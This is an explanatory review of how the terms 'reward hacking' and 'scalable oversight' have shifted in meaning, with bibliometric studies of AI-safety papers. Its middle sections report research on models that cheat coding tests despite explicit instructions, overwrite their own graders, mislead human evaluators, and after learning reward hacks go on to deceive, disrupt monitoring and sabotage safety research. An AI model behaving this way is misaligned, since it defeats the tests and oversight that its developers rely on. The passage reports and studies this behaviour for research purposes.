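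Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and two colleagues replaced the person with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in a network). They called its score the gold score and treated it as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices from 90,000 comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each of these proxies and tracked the gold score.

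They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how much the optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the proxy's errors outweigh that benefit. Both constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the curve is easy to compute. The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

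| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from more answers improves the chosen answer up to about 150 answers and then makes it worse, even though its proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with 60,000 and found that the formula still fit. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit to data they already had.

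The two definitions of reward hacking classify this case differently. Choosing among 60,000 answers gives a higher proxy score than choosing among 150 and a lower gold score, so the proxy and gold rewards are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. But a gold score of 0.66 is still better than the starting score of 0. The curve with these constants returns to zero only at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million answers. Under the stricter threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues, no reward hacking occurs before that point.

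Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in gold scores. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will have a true score 2 points above average, on average, so the average true score keeps rising with the proxy score. Since the gold scores fell, either the noise had a different shape or the proxies were wrong in some more systematic way about extreme answers.

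Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The KL penalty in the usual training formula worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They also tested a 6-billion-parameter language model against one with 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from the optimisation, but it did not exploit the proxy more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found with bigger agents, though two model sizes are too few to be conclusive. The tasks could also explain the difference, because the traffic reward contained one large loophole that only a capable agent could find, while a learned reward model probably has many small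 ones.

Later researchers mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that skip the separate reward model, and that correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and a new formula that accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. They use "over-optimization (or reward hacking)" for performance that can "plateau or degrade", so by then the term could cover performance that had only stopped improving.

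### Reward hacking as an engineering fault

Much of the recent literature uses "reward hacking" to mean a training defect that should be fixed. For example, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model is trained to write biographies, with a reward that has three components, including detail and correctness. In training without a monitor, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. If the two were weighted equally, their sum would have roughly doubled, from 0.53 to 1.07, even though correctness fell by roughly half. The model had learned to add exact dates, award years and names of institutions, many of them false, because each one counted as another verifiable claim.

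The experiment treats a false biography as an imbalance between parts of a score, although the biography could hurt the person it describes. Other papers commonly use "reward hacking" in the same way. *HARVE* (2026) includes "legalese padding", meaning Latin maxims without substance, in its taxonomy of reward hacking in legal answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists long answers, flattery and exploited code as examples.

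A common worry about coding tests is that their scores no longer measure skill. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by one model at a coding benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), one public index of coding agents has scored such attempts as zero since August 2026. This rule protects the ranking and would be sensible even if nobody worried about accidents.

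### Reward hacking as a sign or cause of something worse

Other researchers treat the same behaviour as a symptom. Rogero reproduces a 2025 experiment in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gave a model the same task with different instructions and recorded how often it cheated.

| Added instruction | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
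| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows mean little. All five figures are multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 attempts per row, and in that case 80% and 70% are only two attempts apart. The high rate in every row is more informative. If the model had cheated because it misunderstood what the designer wanted, a plain instruction should have reduced the rate a lot. A padded biography shows that the reward was badly written, but cheating that continues after an explicit request to stop is evidence about how the system treats instructions in general, including instructions about things more important than a coding task.

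A November 2025 study by Anthropic went further and presented reward hacking as a cause of other misbehaviour. It examined hacking learned in the kind of reinforcement learning used for real products. Rogero reports that models that learned to hack their rewards also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the hacks required none of this. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

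The most effective remedy Rogero describes is inoculation prompting, a strange technique in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns the hacks, but the wider misbehaviour is less common. This suggests that the model seems to generalise from doing something its instructions forbid, not from the exploit alone. Rogero says, however, that the effect is poorly understood and that other researchers have found gaps in it.

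At least some of the rise in reported cases of reward hacking may be due to models becoming more capable, rather than more inclined to hack. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* treats the trend as a possible sign of wider misalignment, but also notes that models before 2024 could not have carried out many of the hacks even if they had been inclined to.

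Researchers have not settled whether reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Pan and colleagues expected it to become more pronounced as models grew. Rogero finds that the hacks have become more sophisticated, up to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models that were apparently trying to cheat on their tests. The evidence on frequency is mixed. Two comparisons found that more capable models generally hack more often, though one found an exception in OpenAI's GPT models and the other in Anthropic's Claude models. A third found that more capable models hack less often.

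### One name for all of it

Several recent works put both uses under one name on purpose. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a single mechanism underlies them. A reward model compresses many things people care about into one number, so very different answers can get the same score, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake. Strong optimisation then finds whichever is cheaper to produce. They describe four levels:

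1. exploiting surface features, such as length
2. faking the reasoning behind an answer
3. manipulating the judge
4. tampering with the tests or tools

They expect models to move up these levels as capability and optimisation pressure increase.

The account explains well why padding and tampering can both earn reward, but it is less convincing that padding leads to tampering. A model that pads its answers has not necessarily learned anything about its judge, and the evidence that simple shortcuts lead to deception comes from a few recent experiments like Anthropic's.

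Pooling different kinds of reward hacking also makes it harder to measure. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 items from eleven datasets into one benchmark, whose open-ended part includes both padded answers and programs that overwrite their own grader. If a test set had 900 padded answers and 100 such programs, a detector that caught all the padding and none of the tampering would find 90% of the reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the different mechanisms "should not be pooled into one rate". It cites a comparison in which one model exploited its tests in 0.6% of cases and a version with more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%, but warns that even these figures depend on the particular tasks.

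Safety researchers have broadened the meaning of "reward hacking" too, so it is hard to blame engineers alone for diluting it. Rogero's examples, written for an organisation known for its worries about superintelligence, include a network that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays by recognising which hospital a scan had come from. The network did much worse on unfamiliar scans, which most researchers would call a failure under distributional shift.

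The term "reward hacking" was broad from the start. The 2016 paper used it for a badly tuned advertising system. One of the paper's less famous proposals, the trip wire, has also come back. Amodei and colleagues suggested leaving a plausible vulnerability in a system and watching whether the agent used it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes a 2026 proposal by Roth and others to place detectable opportunities for hacking in test environments. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* describes a related benchmark whose tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule.

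### From a busy judge to a weaker one

The meaning of "scalable oversight" changed more than that of "reward hacking", and in a different direction. In 2016, the problem was that people who could judge a system's work well didn't have time to do so often. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning therefore relied on rare but reliable rewards.

The later proposals drop the assumption that the judgement is reliable. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won. For example, the judge may be unable to check a 50-step proof in full, but if the error is in step 31, the opposing system can point to it and the judge only has to check that step. The method works if exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, which may not be true when the claim is simple to state and the refutation is long.

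In model-assisted critique, a human judge needs help from only one model, but must still decide which of its criticisms are right. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, and people who read the criticisms found more flaws than people who worked alone.

Weak-to-strong generalisation, from OpenAI in 2023, tests what happens when the supervisor simply isn't good enough. The researchers trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stood in for a person who supervises a system more capable than themselves. They measured the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

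$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

For example, a weak model might be right 60% of the time, while a strong model reaches 72% when trained on the weak model's labels and would have reached 80% with correct ones. The recovered share is then 12/20, or 60%. A strong model that copied the weak model, including its mistakes, would recover nothing.

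| Approach | What limits the supervisor | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | Time | Gives accurate rewards on a few occasions |
| Debate | Skill and time | Picks the winner of an argument |
| Model-assisted critique | Skill and attention | Judges the work with a list of possible flaws |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Skill | Gives labels, some of them wrong |

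The difficulty of checking a model's work often enough stopped being the main concern partly because experience with human feedback showed that evaluators can be misled. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make a model more persuasive, so that evaluators accept its wrong answers more often. More frequent checking would solve the problem as stated in 2016, but it doesn't help if the model has learned to pass the checks with wrong answers. Human judgment has become another imperfect proxy, and scalable oversight now includes the question of how to stop models from hacking it.

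*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a forum post by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, applies the term "scalable oversight" where direct evaluation is "not possible and/or practical". The 2016 paper introduced the term for cases where evaluation is impractical, and the 2025 definition adds cases where it is impossible. The safety meaning has become stronger, because concern with systems more capable than their supervisors has moved from the background of the original proposal to close to the centre of the term.

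The part of the problem about reducing the need for human feedback did spread into ordinary engineering, but under other names. Developers who need more feedback than people can supply now often use a language model as the judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It saves a great deal of human time, as Amodei and colleagues wanted, but Wang and colleagues point out that the trained model also inherits the judge's blind spots. Few of the people who use this method would say they work on scalable oversight. The phrase may have kept its meaning because people who only wanted to save money didn't need it.

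Scalable oversight has also depended on a few institutions. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* names OpenAI's Superalignment team as its main backer. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, promising it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, and disbanded it in May 2024. Work on the subject continued elsewhere, and researchers have since begun to use the term a little more loosely. For example, Overman and Bayati used it in 2026 for a penalty on the side effects of language-model agents.

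## How many papers with safety keywords are about safety?

One pair of researchers classified 1,882 conference papers as AI safety. A later pair classified about 514 of them as safety, another 583 as reliability, and most of the rest as general machine learning. So 27% of these papers are about safety, or 58% if reliability counts. All 1,882 had already passed a keyword search and a language model's check, so the share is presumably lower among all papers that contain a safety keyword.

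The figures come from two of three recent studies that sorted large numbers of papers. None of the researchers set out to track the vocabulary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) asked whether people who work on AI safety write papers with people who work on AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They found that 83% of collaborations stay within one of the two groups. In *Whose Safety?*, a preprint written with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) asked whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found no safety paper whose title or abstract names a Black community. In the third study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers to see how well published research fits the idea that AI safety means preventing human extinction, as Kasirzadeh explained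 in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*.

| | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | Two databases of peer-reviewed work, plus some influential preprints | Twelve conferences, including some workshop papers | Main tracks of ten conferences |
| Period | Up to November 2023 | 2020 to 2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | 2020 to 2025 |
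| Papers at the start | 2,783, after a keyword search | 102,329 | 69,290 |
| Method of sorting | The researchers read the papers | 216 keywords, then a language model | Language models read titles and abstracts |
| Papers kept | 383 on safety | 6,442 on safety or ethics | 2,182 on safety, 4,226 on ethics |
| Does reliability count as safety? | Yes, if the paper gives a safety motive | Yes | No |

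### What the keywords catch

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 and added 117 by tracing links from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They reviewed these papers and kept 383, about one in seven.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh dropped papers without a clear safety motive, but they also dropped papers about a single application, so the six in seven they dropped didn't necessarily use the words for something else. They later extended their collection under the same rules, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives safe AI for electrical grids as an example of a subject they leave out. Yet "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" itself used a power grid as an example.

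The search words also influenced what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if a few bad data points don't change its results much, so a search for "robust" finds many papers on noisy data. That helps explain why "noise and outliers" was the largest of the review's eight groups of risk. The group's leading examples are ImageNet-C and the out-of-distribution detection baseline by Hendrycks and Gimpel. Of the five 2016 problems, only safe exploration has a group with a similar name. Reward hacking has no such group, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put papers on wireheading in two different groups. Their leading examples of "system misspecification" are about making a model forget particular data and retraining models quickly.

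The extended collection has 1,780 safety papers, up to July 2025, but 1,397 of them came from 35 organisations known for safety work and from individual researchers. Because the papers were chosen largely by who wrote them, the collection is useful for learning what safety researchers study, but not how everyone else uses their vocabulary.

Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords from surveys organised around the five problems of 2016, which they regard as technical versions of the fears of Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their printed list has only 81 keywords. It includes reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift, but not negative side effects or safe exploration, which may be among the 33 that are missing. Of the five terms, Toner and Acharya's list had only safe exploration, so the two printed lists share none of them, and both omit negative side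 effects.

The list also includes general words such as "testing" and "validation". Roytburg and Miller tried their keywords on 225 papers they had already labelled. The safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers, but also 41% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 conference papers were about safety, keywords with these error rates would match 45 of the 50 and 392 of the other 950, so only about one match in ten would be about safety.

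The main search can't have produced false matches as often as the test did, because only 13% of NeurIPS papers matched any keyword, including the 102 that matched for ethics. Perhaps most of the false matches in the test were ethics papers, or perhaps the keywords changed between the test and the search.

Because of these errors, Roytburg and Miller used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each matching paper by whether its title and abstract showed that its main topic was safety or ethics. Of 11,831 papers with a keyword, 6,442, or 54%, passed this filter. The share was 98% at ICLR, 90% at ICML, 53% at NeurIPS and 35% at the conferences on language processing. ICLR and NeurIPS attract much the same researchers, so it is hard to believe that papers with safety words are almost always about safety or ethics at one and only half the time at the other. More likely, the keyword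 search or the filter worked unevenly, and the 54% is a rough average.

### One abstract, different verdicts

The model's instructions defined AI safety as making sure that advanced AI systems are "robust, reliable, and behave as intended". OpenAI used almost the same phrase in 2016 to describe the shared aim of the five problems. The definition covers robustness and interpretability as well as value alignment and catastrophic risk, so a paper can count as a safety paper without mentioning accidents.

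Silva and Oduro sorted papers by main focus into four classes: safety, reliability, ethics and general machine learning. The safety class covers work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The reliability class covers robustness, uncertainty and explanations for narrow or deployed models. Silva and Oduro say they chose the narrow definition of safety because AI companies' safety frameworks use it, and kept reliability separate so that ordinary improvements in robustness would not count as safety.

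Silva and Oduro identified safety papers in two stages. First, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek screened every paper, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when in doubt. This produced 3,172 candidates for safety. A related model then scored how central the safety concern was to each candidate, and Silva and Oduro removed those where it was only a side note. They call the remaining 2,182 papers "confirmed".

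Whether a paper counts as safety depends on the rules used. The invented abstract about detecting house numbers, used earlier to illustrate the reliability meaning, contains "distributional shift" and "out-of-distribution", both on Roytburg and Miller's list, and their definition of safety includes robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would probably accept its sentence about self-driving cars as a safety motive. Silva and Oduro, however, classify uncertainty estimates and the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability. The table applies the published rules to this and three other kinds of paper. Its verdicts are inferred from those rules, not taken from labels in the data.

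| Kind of paper | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar photographs | Safety, under noise and outliers | Safety | Reliability |
| Attacks that fool an image classifier | Safety, under adversarial attacks | Safety, if the abstract has a listed keyword | Reliability |
| Attacks that make a language model break its rules | Safety, under adversarial attacks | Safety | Safety |
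| A simulated robot that learns within a collision limit | Safety, under unsafe exploration | Safety, if the abstract has a listed keyword | Probably not safety |

### What happened to the 1,882 papers

Silva and Oduro compared their classes with Roytburg and Miller's labels by matching titles. They matched 4,317 of 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies covered. The counts below come from their rounded percentages, so a column can be off by a paper or two.

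| Class in the later study's first screen | Labelled safety by Roytburg and Miller | Labelled explainability | Labelled ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 514 (27.3%) | 66 (19.2%) | 98 (4.7%) |
| Reliability | 583 (31.0%) | 153 (44.5%) | 94 (4.5%) |
| General machine learning | 604 (32.1%) | 62 (18.0%) | 201 (9.6%) |
| Ethics | 181 (9.6%) | 63 (18.3%) | 1,696 (81.1%) |
| Total | 1,882 | 344 | 2,091 |

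The two studies agree on ethics about four times in five and on safety about once in four. They disagree most on papers from the machine learning conferences. The later screen classified only 37% of the matched NeurIPS papers as safety or ethics, compared with 97% of those from the main conference on fairness and accountability.

The later definition covers only highly capable systems, so the table doesn't show that 73% of safety papers have lost their safety meaning. That definition excludes a cleaning robot that breaks a vase and the speech recogniser that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used to introduce distributional shift. According to Silva and Oduro, the earlier study's broader definition follows *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 roadmap in which two of the 2016 paper's authors treated robustness as part of safety. Silva and Oduro's definition also includes deliberate misuse,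 which the 2016 paper had set aside.

The 583 papers are therefore classed as reliability mostly because of how the classes are defined. Some may even use the keywords in the safety sense, judged by the three questions at the start about harm, stronger systems and metrics. For example, a paper on a detector that brakes a simulated car and is scored on collisions could easily be classed as reliability because the detector's model is narrow.

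The 604 papers in general machine learning look more like evidence that the vocabulary spread without the concern for safety. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, where an algorithm is cautious in its estimates or choices. But Gemini had classified the papers as mainly about safety from the same abstracts, so they were more than chance keyword matches. "Safe" was also used loosely in reinforcement learning before 2016, and a paper that continues the older usage isn't evidence that the word lost its meaning.

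The 27% is probably slightly too high even on the strict definition, because the screen classified doubtful cases as safety. In the whole corpus, the second stage removed 31% of the papers that the first had classified as safety. If it removed the same share of the 514, about 354 would remain, or 19% of the 1,882. That is probably too low, since papers that both studies classified as safety should be clearer cases than most.

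About 15 in every 100 papers found by a plain search for safety keywords are about safety in the strict sense, if 54% of papers with a keyword pass the first study's filter and 27% of those pass the later screen. Including reliability raises this to about 32. This rough estimate assumes that papers with safety keywords passed the filter as often as papers with ethics keywords, because Roytburg and Miller don't report the two rates separately.

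### Thirty-eight times as many papers

Silva and Oduro's study is also the best available source on growth at the main conferences. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The table's figure for 2021 and 2022 is their total minus the counts for the other years.

| Year | Accepted papers | Confirmed safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
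| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, but the conferences themselves almost tripled in size:

$$\frac{1{,}282}{34} \approx 38, \qquad \frac{20{,}160}{6{,}946} \approx 2.9, \qquad \frac{38}{2.9} \approx 13$$

The share of safety papers therefore rose about 13-fold. If it had stayed at its 2020 level, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025. Conference growth can explain 65 of the additional papers, but nearly 1,200 others need another explanation. In 2025 safety also overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

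Part of the remaining growth could come from how Silva and Oduro define safety. They classify a paper on attacks as reliability if the target is a narrow vision model and as safety if the target is a large language model. Many researchers moved from image classifiers to language models in these years. Someone who studied attacks throughout, with the same motives and much the same methods, could have published a reliability paper in 2020 and a safety paper in 2025. Yearly figures for the reliability class would help show how much of the growth came from this shift. If reliability shrank as safety grew, part of the growth would be due to relabeling.

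The change in topics within safety fits this explanation. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking, defending, constraining and evaluating models rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro connect this shift to the spread of chat models. The number of papers on agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, stayed about the same, going from 6 of 34 to about 8 of 1,282. Silva and Oduro write that the topic "almost disappeared" because its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% as the total grew.

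Roytburg and Miller's broader count, which combines safety and ethics papers, rose more slowly, from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, less than a fourfold increase. Much of the difference in growth is due to ethics papers, which started from a larger base. The count for 2025 is 1,275, but it lacks papers from that year's NeurIPS and ICML, so the drop is not evidence of a decline.

### One name out of five

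Silva and Oduro sort the safety papers into 19 topics, and only one of the five 2016 terms, scalable oversight, is used as a topic name. That topic has 113 papers, which is 5% of the safety papers and about one in 600 of all the papers they examined. It is a little surprising that the term survived as a heading, since it did not appear in the earlier workshop calls.

The three largest topics are interpretability, with 761 papers; red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), with 422; and alignment training, with 398. Together they make up 72% of the total, and none was among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

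The other four terms may still be common in papers filed under broader labels. Silva and Oduro took their topics from recent research agendas and gave each paper one main topic. A paper on a language model that hacks its reward would probably go under alignment training or scalable oversight. Under their rules, work on distributional shift mostly belongs in reliability, unless it is about highly capable systems. Papers on safe exploration could be in reliability or general machine learning. The NeurIPS paper on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, isn't in the corpus because Silva and Oduro left out the tracks for datasets and benchmarks. The 19 topics are evidence of how people who write agendas now divide the subject, but poor evidence of which words appear in the papers.

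A paper can also be in the safety class without having the safety meaning, because the class's definition includes the question about more capable systems but not the one about harm. According to Silva and Oduro, 37% of the abstracts in the class describe no harm. Only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% in ethics. Silva and Oduro did not count mentions of catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in these two figures, so the 11% could leave out an abstract about preventing a disaster.

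Nearly all the safety papers (94%) rely on automated metrics, and under 1% use evidence from deployed systems, so hardly any researchers checked their results against real accidents. An automated metric can track harm quite well, as a count of simulated collisions does, so these figures alone don't show whether a better score would mean fewer accidents.

Papers about the dangers that dominate public discussion are also rare. Only 28, or 1.3%, are mainly about deception by models, controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Researchers at AI companies often publish such work as reports or preprints, which the study leaves out, so the figure describes the main tracks of conferences better than the field as a whole.

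### Can the labels be trusted?

Both conference studies depend on language models, and the researchers checked them in different ways. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

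Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of the filter's decisions by hand. They report a kappa of 0.925 between their two annotators, but this seems to be the plain rate of agreement, since the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120 decisions (92.5%). If each had accepted half of the papers, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.85, which is still high. Each annotator also agreed with the model on more than 90% of the decisions. But the sample came from three conferences in three different years and did not include ICLR, where the filter accepted nearly every paper.

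Silva and Oduro ran a second language model, Google's Gemma 4, on samples of their papers with the same instructions.

| Decision | Agreement between the two models | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as safety or ethics, or drop | 98% | 0.89 |
| Which of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 |
| Is the concern more than a side note? | 85% | 0.46 |

The last decision is the weakest, and the growth figures depend on it. About 77% of the screened papers passed this test, so two models that passed papers at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Silva and Oduro also report a score of 0.79 on another measure of agreement that is less sensitive to this imbalance. The trend itself seems reliable, because the number of safety papers rises steeply with or without the second stage.

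One author then judged all 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's own model on 73% of them. In the first screen, the author sided with it on only 12 of 30. The other 18 were all papers that the model had kept but should have dropped, as one would expect from its instructions. Nobody checked the labels on which the models agreed, so errors made by both would have gone undetected.

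In these checks, two models with the same instructions agreed on the class 95% of the time. When the instructions differed, as in the reclassification table, the overlap on safety was only 27%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because most papers in the full corpus are plainly about neither safety nor ethics and so are easy to agree on. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of definition matters much more than the choice of model.

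Another limit is that Silva and Oduro's models used only titles and abstracts, so they would miss a link to accidents that a researcher explains only in the body of a paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read full texts, which is better for judging motives but restricted them to a few hundred papers. They acknowledge that their labels may be biased.

### The missing years

Both conference studies begin in 2020, so neither covers the four years after the release of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", when any early lead of its terms over their rivals should have been visible. They also lack the pre-2016 papers needed for a before-and-after comparison. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do include older work, and they found that the number of papers per year had been increasing since 2016, which they attribute partly to the rise of deep learning. Their 383 papers, spread over eight kinds of risk and many years,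 are too few to track individual terms.

A researcher could fill part of the gap with fairly little work. Roytburg and Miller released their data with the published version of their paper in July 2026, and Silva and Oduro promise to release theirs. The researcher could search the abstracts for each of the five terms and note the class of every matching paper. This would show how often "reward hacking" or "distributional shift" now appears in papers on safety, reliability or neither. For 2016 to 2019, the researcher would first have to collect and classify the proceedings, most of which are freely available online.

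## Is absorption into reliability research a success or a loss?

When Silva and Oduro reclassified papers that an earlier study had labelled as AI safety, they put slightly more of them under reliability than under safety. People who worry about AI accidents disagree about whether to welcome this. Some see it as the outcome "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant to bring about. Others object that companies would pay for reliability anyway, or that the safety label makes ordinary progress look like something more. Some critics think the 2016 terms left out too much from the start, whoever used them.

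### Safety as ordinary engineering

"Concrete Problems" proposed experiments that needed only a speech dataset or a simulated pole, and it kept superintelligence out of the argument. If ordinary researchers then took up distributional shift as a normal technical problem, the plan worked. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" took a similar approach in 2021. Hendrycks explains in a later forum post that the paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post argues for many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk. Researchers who mention only reliability in a paper may therefore also be worried about existential risk.

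Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the broad definition is both correct and tactful. They warn that if AI safety is defined as preventing extinction, the public will overlook the rest of the field, and people who reject the predictions of extinction may resist safety measures altogether. They also point out that aviation, medicine and the internet each developed safety practices as the technology spread, and they want AI safety to continue that tradition. They mapped which terms occur together in the abstracts they reviewed, found four clusters, and matched each to older work. For example, they likened safe reinforcement learning to control theory and research on robust classifiers to reliability engineering.

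But similar aims don't guarantee similar practice. Aircraft engineers test real machines in the conditions those machines will face, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves found little real-world testing of robots and other physical systems. They also found that algorithms tested in experiments often lack theoretical guarantees, and that the roughly 10% of papers that prove something often include no experiments. Accuracy on blurred photographs falls far short of what an aircraft engineer would call reliability. So far, machine learning has mostly absorbed the 2016 problems into benchmark research, which is less than the two researchers are asking for.

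A system can also be reliable and harmful, like a robot that breaks the vase on every trip because that route is fastest. Reliability engineering is therefore a better comparison for safe exploration and distributional shift, where "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumed a correct objective, than for side effects or reward hacking.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't want to abandon work on existential risk. They expect a broader field to attract more funding and bring fresh perspectives to that subject too. This prediction is plausible, but their review of published papers can't test it.

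### Would companies do this work anyway?

Andrew Critch, who had co-organised the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop, was much less enthusiastic about robustness. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, November 2020), he scored ten areas by how much they would help to prevent AI from causing disasters on the scale of human extinction. He also estimated how neglected each area was, meaning how far technical progress fell short of what was needed. He calls the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows four of the ten areas, scored out of ten.

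| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Critch gives robustness a low score mainly because companies need it. Products that fail whenever conditions change are hard to sell, so he expects companies to fund the research themselves, and its main effect to be to speed up and expand AI deployment. He adds that robustness researchers seldom think about how society works, so they overlook the consequences of what they help to build. He still recommends studying robustness, and lists the detection baseline by Hendrycks and Gimpel and its successor ODIN as instructive. He expected preference learning to take off in the 2020s for similar commercial reasons,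 and it did, in the form of human feedback for language models.

He rates work on side effects higher, but thinks it concentrates on the wrong kind, accidents rather than externalities. He defines an accident as harm to the person the system is working for, and an externality as harm to somebody else. Externalities are harder to notice, especially when several systems cause one together. Suppose two delivery robots from different companies each stop in a sensible place but together block a fire exit. Neither robot did anything wrong by itself, and a court would struggle to say who was responsible.

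Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, disputed the argument about robustness in the comments below Critch's post. They disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch's view is roughly that companies release a product once it is reliable enough. If a company sells a delivery drone as soon as 99% of its flights are free of faults, better research might bring the release forward by a year, but the drone would still fail on 1% of flights. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies add up several qualities. If the drone needs 150 points in total, the company might have released it with 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. After the research, it might release a slower drone with 90 for reliability and 60 for speed, and people would be safer. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly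 right.

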